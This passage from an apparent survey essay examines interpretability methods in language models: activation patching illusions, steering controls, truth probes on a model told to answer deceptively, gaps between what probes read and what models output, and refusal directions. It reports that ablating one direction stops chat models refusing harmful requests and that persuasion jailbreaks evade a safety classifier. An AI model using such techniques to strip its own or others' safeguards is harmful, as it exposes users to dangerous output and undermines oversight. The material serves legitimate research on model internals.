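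Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 predicts it partly from which name came first. They used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to find directions along which swapping activations would reverse that information. Swapping along one direction in an MLP layer cut the correct name's lead in logits by 47% on average. Swapping the whole layer's activation increased the lead by 8%, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries the information. When they deleted the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the 47% cut fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream cut the lead by 141%, enough on average to put the wrong name ahead, and still cut it by 127.5%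 after the same deletion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the MLP swap changed GPT-2's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A name's lead over the other name can halve while its probability falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter even if swapping it alone changes few answers.

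Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They calculate that in the three-unit network the genuine direction, (0,0,1), fails the deletion test too, moving the output only from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on not rescaling what remains of the direction after the deletion. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, it moves the output to 5, but so does the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, and where swapping the whole layer gives separate evidence.

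In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to test how easily experimenters could be misled. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour didn't change, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes worked mostly through planted pathways, at least when the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. Rewarding a search only for the right output doesn't steer it towards the mechanism the model normally uses.

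Liu and Chen found that rejecting interventions that take the activation far from normal ones doesn't work as a safeguard against misleading results. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures identified successes through a planted pathway with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because these misleading interventions tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

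### Controls

The most basic control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of equal size. In Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues removed the direction separating text from images and tested the model on text-only puzzles. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation and rose by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic, so the removal had not simply damaged the model. None of the 101 random directions they tested matched the effect.

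Equal length is a weak standard for control directions, however, because a hidden state usually extends very little along a random direction, so removing that direction takes away almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also chose control directions whose removal took away as much of the activation as removing the real one. In a test on a block of eight layers, removing the real direction lowered spatial accuracy by 15.2 points more than logic accuracy. For the stricter controls, this difference averaged −1.9 points.

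Reversing the sign of the intervention is another check. If removing a concept impairs an ability because the model needs that concept, amplifying it or putting it back should reduce the impairment. General damage to the model would probably impair the ability in both directions.

Testing an intervention at several strengths helps to reveal when it is too strong. An effect that grows steadily from small strengths is more convincing than one that appears only at a strength of 20. Where full removal wasn't suitable, Zhang and colleagues used the smallest strength that had a stable, selective effect, and confirmed the chosen strengths on questions they had not used to select them. In one model, Liquid, the effect appeared abruptly rather than gradually, which makes it weaker evidence.

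The experimenter must also check that the output is still coherent. A model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing, but that does not show whether it had used a concept of harm to refuse.

These checks don't rule out a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, steering along the misleading direction changes the output in proportion to the steering strength, and reversing the direction reverses the change. Liu and Chen therefore hold the later units within the range seen in normal runs with the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. When a planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range, this test was good at identifying interventions that succeeded through the pathway, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

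The planted pathways served as a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, which shows what the test can miss. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. Given how the test performed on the planted pathways, this is good evidence against dormant pathways that rely on such units, but much weaker evidence against those that rely on abnormal combinations of units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did rely on out-of-range units, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model normally uses. When ablating a concept has no effect, the matching positive control is to ablate a concept the model is known to use. If that has no effect either, the first result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

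### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to a probe for truth. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". The probe direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing that direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use something along it.

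They then split the activations into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. Each feature has a direction d and, on a given prompt, an activation strength f. Its contribution to the probe's reading is

f × (w·d)

where w is the probe's weight vector. Ranking features by w·d alone ignores how active they are. A feature with w·d = 0.9 that is never active contributes nothing, while one with w·d = 0.3 and a strength of 10 contributes 3.

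Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features at a time, chosen in different ways.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe, including activation strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Close to the probe, and the answer is sensitive to them | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| The answer is most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
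| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Features chosen with activation statistics flipped nearly three times as many answers as those closest to the probe, and the two sets shared only three features. The features closest to the probe shifted its reading more than the set in the second row did, but flipped half as many answers. An experimenter who tested only the features closest to the probe would have greatly underestimated how much the model used the direction.

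Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction, which supports the probe fairly well. However, a feature's angle to the probe is not a reliable measure of its importance.

The flips did not make the model more honest. In a run of 800 statements with the set from the second row, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Of the answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistent direction as a sign of causal control, but it arose partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left few "False" answers to flip. The coherence check was also lenient, because it accepted any "True" or "False" output, whether or not it made sense as an answer.

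The main results cover one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task with one-word answers, using 600 statements in each of five runs. A second probe, trained to detect code written to cheat on tests, failed a preliminary check in Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing 50 features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the real ones, so removing them could not test whether the model used what the probe detected.

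## Cases where a readable concept drives the answer, and cases where it does not

The language of a model's reply is one of the clearest examples of a readable concept that also controls the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, gave seven models, with about 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, thousands of sentence pairs in two languages and recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Among the directions along which these states varied most, Srivastav picked the one that best separated the two languages at each layer, and steered along it:

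h' = h + a·D·v

D is the average distance along v between English and Chinese hidden states, so setting a = 1 moves a typical English state to about where a typical Chinese one lies along v.

In the Chinese-to-English test, Chinese characters made up 89% of the unsteered output of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B. Steering at layer 18 with strength a = 2 cut this to 0.3%. In a comparison with random directions of the same size, steering along the language axis left 0.1% Chinese characters, while steering along the random directions left 86.6%. Some of these strengths take the hidden state well outside its normal range, but in a Spanish-to-Chinese test, a = 1 at layer 20 was enough to switch the language completely.

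The evidence that the axis is necessary is weaker. Srivastav set the component along v to its average over both languages, which erases the distinction between them. This hardly changed Qwen's output when applied in early and middle layers. The share of Chinese characters dropped only when the change was made at the last layer, where it fell to 17.6%. Either the model holds other copies of the information or later layers restore it.

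Moderate steering left most of Qwen's other abilities intact. On 200 school science questions, it made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%. Most of that drop came from badly formatted answers, since 92.5% of the 174 answers in a valid format were correct. Under strong steering, Qwen reasoned in Chinese every time but gave no valid answers.

Galeone and colleagues found a second case in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2-2B. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wraps it in a code fence, a pair of markers made of backticks. They took the stored vector the model uses to score the token "{", which begins bare JSON, subtracted the vector for the backticks, and rescaled the result to length 1. The hidden state's component along this direction shows whether the model is about to write a fence. Adding the direction at layers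 20 to 25 with a strength of 3.5 removed the fence from every reply, and all the answers were still correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

If u₁ and u₂ are the stored vectors for "{" and the backticks, and v is the unit vector along u₁ − u₂, then adding a·v to the final hidden state raises the score of "{" relative to the backticks by a × |u₁ − u₂|, ignoring rescaling. The direction can therefore be used to read or change the model's choice between the two tokens just before the model makes it. When Galeone and colleagues built a second direction from the activations of fenced and unfenced runs, it was almost perpendicular to the first. The code fence example shows that one vector can be used both to read and to change a choice, but not that a direction found by comparing activations will usually work for both.

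### Invented places and the 83-degree angle

Galeone and colleagues asked the same model, Gemma, 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated the two groups on questions it had not been trained on. Gemma still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

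The probe's task may have been easy, because many of the names sound invented. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), which suggests that Gemma encodes how familiar a name is and not only whether it sounds invented.

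The researchers then compared the direction that detects invented names with one that produces refusals. They built both from the stored vectors of likely opening words. For detection, they averaged the vectors for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and subtracted the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". For refusal, they averaged "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

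Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a small but real alignment, since it is about six times the chance level. But the two lists have three words in common:

| Word | Weight in detection | Weight in refusal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1/5 | +1/4 | +0.05 |
| The | −1/5 | −1/4 | +0.05 |
| It | +1/5 | −1/4 | −0.05 |

If all the stored vectors were unrelated and had length 1, only these words would contribute to the dot product, which would be 0.05. The two directions would have lengths of about 0.63 and 0.71 before rescaling, so their cosine would be 0.05 / (0.63 × 0.71), or about 0.11. The word lists alone can therefore explain nearly all of the 0.12. The same lists would produce a similar overlap in any other model, so we can conclude little from the values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, or from the cosine staying the same after Gemma was tuned to follow instructions.

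The detecting and refusal directions remain distinct even when the detecting direction is built from activations, without a word list. The cosine between them was −0.06. This detecting direction identified invented names perfectly, but adding it made Gemma refuse less often. Adding the detecting direction built from words cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% without causing any refusals of real questions. However, that direction also directly promotes openings such as "Unfortunately", so it is not purely a detector.

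### Why the angle does not predict control

Galeone and colleagues considered and rejected the idea that a small angle between the detecting and controlling directions means a behaviour is easy to steer. Code fences are very easy to steer, but their angle is zero only because the same vector is used for both directions. For code fences, the cosine between the controlling direction and a detector built separately from activations was close to chance, as it was for invented names.

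A second problem is that many directions can detect the same thing. Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state are both 1 for invented names and both 0 for real ones, and the later layers use only the second. The directions (1,0) and (0,1) both detect invented names perfectly, although they are perpendicular. Only steering along (0,1) changes the answer. The angle between the detector and the controlling direction is either 0 or 90 degrees, depending on which detector the experimenter built. Gemma's two detectors, one built from words and one from activations, had a cosine of only 0.11.

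The angle also does not predict how models behave without steering. Meta's small Llama 3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about invented things, while Qwen2.5-1.5B refused about 40% of them.

Galeone and colleagues propose a functional test of whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The code-fence direction does so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separates invented from real names with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The test is sensible, but they have tried it on only two behaviours.

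Their rotation experiment also suggests that the angle matters little. They rotated the detecting direction step by step towards the refusing one and added the result at a fixed strength. Without any intervention, Gemma refused 12 of 20 invented questions. It refused 17 with the unrotated detecting direction, 16 with a perpendicular direction pointing towards refusal, and 17 or 18 at the angles in between. The researchers chose a rotation of 15 degrees and tested it on harder questions, with 30 in each group. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They did not report how the unrotated direction performed on these questions, so the rotation may not have contributed to the improvement.

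### Paper gains and real wagers

People often take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether language models show this "realization effect". The models' choices depended on how a prompt described the earlier gain or loss, but not in the way people's do. After settled losses, for example, the models wagered more when the loss was larger, whereas people become more cautious.

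Walsh and Barkett then computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about a paper outcome and one about a settled outcome. The direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new pairs, including some that another model had written. However, it did little to predict the model's wagers after they controlled for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompt. Without these controls, a prompt one standard deviation further towards "settled" came with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The controls reduced this difference to 5 francs, and it was no longer statistically significant.

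Comparing the two prompts in each pair is a stricter test. If the model used this direction to set its wager, pairs whose prompts were further apart along it should also have had larger differences in wager. The correlation was 0.072, so the direction accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in wager differences. For a separate rating of risk preference, the correlation was 0.001.

Steering had no clearer effect. Steering towards "settled" at a strength of 50 raised the average wager by 7 francs, and steering towards "paper" at the same strength raised it by 12. The median change was zero at every strength. Each comparison excluded about a quarter of the 648 prompts because the model didn't return usable numbers.

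Gemma may still use the distinction in some cases. In a positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked it to label each scenario as paper or settled, a task that depends directly on the concept. Steering at a strength of 100 raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14% to 20%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 12%. Even without steering, Gemma labelled just 52% of the scenarios correctly, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Because steering barely changed the label, its failure to change the wager is weak evidence that Gemma doesn't use the distinction. The models also didn't show the human effect to begin with, so there may have been little for the direction to control.

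### Missed medical emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a threatened suicide. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model itself caught only 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does.

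The difference between AUROC and sensitivity is not meaningful, because they measure different things. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, whatever the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous cases that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose two hazardous cases score 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 100%, but the sensitivity is 0% with a threshold of 0.5 and 100% with a threshold of 0.25. A model with excellent information could therefore show a gap of any size, depending on its threshold.

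Comparing the probe and Qwen on accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly. Qwen caught 65 hazards and correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases, for an accuracy of 70%. The gap is therefore 26 points, about half the published gap.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers scored the replies. They counted a hazard as caught only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider did not count. With a better list of phrases, sensitivity rose to 72.9%, so about half of the 79 recorded misses were scoring errors.

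The probe's score is also inflated. Of the 400 cases, 200 were descriptions written by a doctor and 200 were real messages, and 132 of the descriptions were hazardous compared with 12 of the messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe scored 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the words. Some of the 98.2% may therefore reflect writing style and vocabulary, although the model still missed 39 hazards under the better scoring.

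Basu and colleagues tried four ways of turning the readable information into correct answers. The most successful was steering Qwen along the difference between its average hidden state for hazards it had caught and for those it had missed. At strength 10, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made Qwen miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. At strength 1, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones. A random direction at strength 5 caused more misses than it corrected, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test one at strength 10.

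Another method increased the activity of 20 features in a sparse autoencoder and changed none of the results. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But the method also replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would probably alter at least a few answers, so the intervention may never have been applied to the model.

### Questions without answers

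The gap looks even wider for questions that nobody can answer, such as predictions about the distant future. On the SelfAware dataset, which contains 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions, a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B distinguished the two kinds with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

The model also declined to answer 27.4% of the answerable questions, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether a question had an answer. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" side of the direction than the ones it declined. If the model relied on this direction to decide when to abstain, the questions it declined should have been further towards that side.

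These figures have weaknesses. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, and the experimenters checked only 15 of its classifications by hand. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while the unanswerable ones were collected separately, so the probe might have learned to recognise quiz questions. The experimenters didn't steer along the direction or ablate it, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses it for anything else.

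### Right inside, wrong on the answer sheet

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) measured the gap in a way that avoids the problem of thresholds. They trained two probes on the hidden state at the last token of a multiple-choice question. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. The knowledge probe's accuracy can then be compared directly with the model's.

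On most tests of factual knowledge, the two were about equal. On questions about school science and medical research, for example, the probe was at most 0.2 points better. The gap was large on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and on BBQ-Age, which tests for stereotypes about age.

To close the gap, Park and colleagues changed the hidden state by the smallest amount that made the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. For example, if the knowledge probe scores two options (2,0) and the prediction probe scores them (0,1), the method shifts the hidden state until the prediction probe also scores them (2,0). They tried this at one, three and six layers, and the table shows the best result of the three.

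| Test | Model | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| BBQ-Age | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 50.3% | 49.6% |

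On TruthfulQA, the repair closed 86% of the gap in Llama but only 25% in Qwen. When Qwen wrote its own answers instead of picking an option, the repair raised its TruthfulQA score by only 2.5 points, and its accuracy on mathematics fell slightly.

The repair copies the knowledge probe's output into a second part of the hidden state, and its success shows that this second part controls the model's answer. It does not show that the model had already computed the right answer, because the repair would work just as well if a person with the answer key supplied the information. Whether the model had computed it depends entirely on what the knowledge probe was detecting.

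The knowledge probe misses some of what a model can do. On the mathematics questions, the probe found the right option for Qwen only 50.3% of the time. Qwen got 91.6% right when it could write freely, presumably because it worked out most of the solution while writing.

### What could explain the gap

One explanation is that the probe has learned something the model never computed. A probe trained on thousands of labelled questions can learn a rule that holds in one dataset, even if the model encodes only the features that the rule combines. On BBQ, the right answer is often that the information given is insufficient. The model chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. The probes could learn from their training examples that this option is often correct, but the model was given no examples. The probes' directions also transferred poorly from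 one dataset to another, which fits this explanation, although there was some transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ. The explanation also accounts for much of the triage result, where authorship and wording were strong clues, and possibly for the unanswerable questions. It is less convincing for invented names, since Gemma also distinguished familiar real names from obscure ones.

A second possibility is that the probe and the output differ in calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches how often they are right. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 49% and a probe gives it 51%, the two disagree, but that is little reason to think the model is hiding an answer it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Probes were often more accurate mainly because they were better calibrated on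 questions where the model was unsure. In other cases, the probe and the output were each better on different questions, so combining them improved accuracy. It was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the model was confidently wrong.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also found a difference between unsure and confident errors. Sadeghi and Becker sampled several answers to each factual question from three models, then steered the models towards "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. A model close to the threshold for abstaining evidently needs only a little steering to cross it. Calibration could therefore explain some of the missed hazards and some of the multiple-choice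 errors, but not answers the model gives with great confidence.

Such confident errors may arise because another signal outweighs the readable one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models short texts that contradict common sense, such as one stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the text at least 97% of the time. The models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered correctly only 35% to 53% of the time. Their yes-or-no answers were also confident, with an average uncertainty about equal to that of a 94-to-6 split.

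Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. It was right 26% of the time when it had to say yes or no about a cause, and 99% of the time when it had to choose between two options, labelled A and B, that showed the cause and effect in opposite orders. The information was clearly available to the model, but the yes-or-no form seems to have made it rely more on common sense.

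Removing the probe's direction from a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B eliminated 96% of the difference between its predictions for paired questions with cause and effect reversed, but changing the component along that direction didn't reliably change its answers. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of 42 errors. Ding and Zhang made this swap at layer 27 of 28, where the hidden state already contains a nearly finished answer, so the result is less impressive than it looks. They also acknowledge that the original probe might partly have detected the form of the question. On a more carefully controlled set of questions, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them.

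Competing signals may also explain why the model goes wrong on invented names. For the question about Norlandia, Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma's last layer gave "Nor", the beginning of the name, a probability of about 99%. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the detecting direction was typically 12 times as large as the part along it. But this imbalance was even greater for real names, so it can't by itself explain the errors.

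The remaining explanation is that the experimenter steered along a poor direction. The best direction for detecting a concept is often a bad one for changing it, for purely statistical reasons. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by (4,1), and that within each class the first number varies a lot, with a variance of 16, while the second has a variance of only 1. The best linear detector divides each difference by the corresponding variance:

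(4/16, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)

The detector relies mostly on the second number, although the classes differ mostly in the first. Its direction is about 62 degrees from the line connecting the two class averages, and a large push along it moves the hidden state to a region where neither class normally lies.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models, at different layers and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. This pattern doesn't always hold. In Srivastav's experiment, the axis switched the language about twice as often as the difference in means did for a change of the same size.

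Walsh and Barkett used the difference in means in the failed wager experiment, as Galeone and colleagues did for the direction that made Gemma refuse less, so a badly chosen probe direction can't explain the failure. But the layer may have been wrong, or the direction may have had little connection to the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's output step to the hidden states of intermediate layers and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 groups of simple prompts in five models, the best score at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The continent a place belongs to was easy to read this way and easy to steer, but whether a number is odd or even was neither. At layer 15 of Gemma 2-2B, a small trained network could recover the right answer for more than 70% of prompts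 in each of five groups, but the output step recovered none, and steering there had no effect.

This fits the finding that directions built from output words had the most influence on Gemma's answers about invented names. It is also nearly true by definition, since Billa measured success by how much steering raised the probability of a single token. When the prompts differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation across groups was weak and not statistically significant. A low score also doesn't mean that a concept has no effect on a model's answers. In the triage experiment, words such as "emergency" had an average rank of about 13,000 in the vocabulary at the last layer, even for the hazards that Qwen caught.

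Another predictor is how consistent the concept's direction is across prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 datasets of paired answers, where one answer shows some behaviour and the other doesn't. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions. The average difference can separate the two classes well even when the individual differences point in varied directions, but steering with it then pushes many prompts in a direction that is wrong for them. Walsh and Barkett's 756 pairs would allow the same check for paper and settled gains.

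## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in each of 13 open-weight chat models, removing a single direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. At first, this made refusal look like another clear case of a readable direction that controls the answer.

This direction came from comparing harmful requests, which the models generally refused, with harmless ones, which they generally answered. The comparison therefore could not separate harm from refusal, just as Frank's questions could not separate political sensitivity from China. Many researchers understandably took the direction to represent both harmfulness and refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), for example, use "refusal direction" and "harmfulness direction" for the same vector in *The Geometry of Refusal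 in Large Language Models*. If removing the direction stops a refusal, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful and comply anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish between these two cases.

### Two positions in the prompt

After the user's message, chat software adds a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

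To separate harmfulness from refusal, they collected harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether the hidden states for these instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for answered harmless ones.

| Exception | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
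| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The hidden states therefore group at the first position by harmfulness and at the second by how the model will respond. For some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, Zhao and colleagues found a weak refusal signal but a strong harmfulness signal. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, whereas Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%.

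The grouping at the first position may partly reflect how the instructions end rather than whether they are harmful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much of the variation in the harm reading depended on the instruction's last token, and found that this token explained the readings in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. If harmful instructions in one dataset tend to end in a word and harmless ones in another tend to end in a full stop, a direction can separate them by punctuation. Answered and refused harmful instructions from the same dataset would then also group together.

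After the paper removed the average effect of each final token, the harm readings of models trained on the same data still had a mean corrected correlation of 0.74 in 21 of the data mixes. The models therefore share some signal at this position beyond that average effect, although the correlation alone doesn't establish that the signal is harmfulness.

### Separate directions can still be connected

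Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result for a multilingual model. The model's harm directions for English and several Indian languages were closely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.90, but at every layer the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change in the hidden state that accompanied refusal.

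The angle between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer, however. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most closely aligned around layer 12 and moved apart in the late layers. An experimenter could therefore conclude that they were almost the same or almost unrelated, depending on the layer measured.

Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, as Wollschläger and colleagues stress. Suppose harm is the first number in a hidden state and refusal is the second, so their directions are perpendicular. A request gives (3,0), and a later layer adds the first number to the second, which produces (3,3). Removing the harm component before that layer gives (0,0), and the layer then leaves the refusal component at 0, because refusal in this example depends entirely on the harm component.

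Zhao and colleagues made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests by steering them along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. This result doesn't show whether the harmfulness direction represents harm or is just a second refusal direction.

### The reply-inversion test

To find out, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request harmful and producing a typical refusal word lead to opposite answers. It works as follows:

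1. The experimenter places a request inside a question. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, for example, and asks whether this could cause harm.
2. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Without steering, it answers "No" for a cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
3. The experimenter steers along one of the two directions and asks again.

If a direction makes the model treat the cake as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only promotes the language of refusal, the answer should stay "No". The examples in the researchers' conference slides follow this pattern:

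| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The bottom right cell is the most informative for the refusal direction. For the cake, the model would also answer "No" if the steering had done nothing. For the bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No, this could not cause harm", whereas a direction that represented harmfulness should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

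The harmfulness direction can't simply be promoting the word "Certainly" either, since adding the direction to an ordinary request makes the model refuse. The best explanation for both effects is that the direction changes how the model classifies the request.

The researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong swaps the test's two answers in one sentence, as a reader there noticed. Another reader objected, more seriously, that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, because a model that refused would decline to answer at all. If steering along the "refusal direction" mostly produces the answer "No", perhaps the direction doesn't control refusal.

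The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. They thought the model may have learned during fine-tuning to use certain words when it refuses, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to output those words. They left open whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer. They expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

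The objection limits what the test shows about refusal, but it doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction. A version of the test with neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would help. If the refusal direction encodes only refusal words, it should have little effect on the choice between A and B. If it also lowers the model's estimate of harm, the answer for the bomb should still change.

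Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two newer models along a harm direction, which reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a second Llama experiment, which matched the size of the steering and added a random direction as a control, the harm direction reversed no replies and made "safe" judgements more likely. The causal evidence from this replication therefore comes from Qwen alone, where most replies did not change.

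### Does the refusal depend on the judgement?

The reply-inversion test shows that a direction can change a model's answers about harm, but not how much the model relies on that direction when deciding whether to refuse an ordinary request.

Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, using 42 matched pairs of requests that led to opposite moral judgements. Swapping activations within a pair changed the readings for both refusal and moral approval or disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson then limited the swap to a few directions associated with moral content and measured how much of the full effect remained.

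| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

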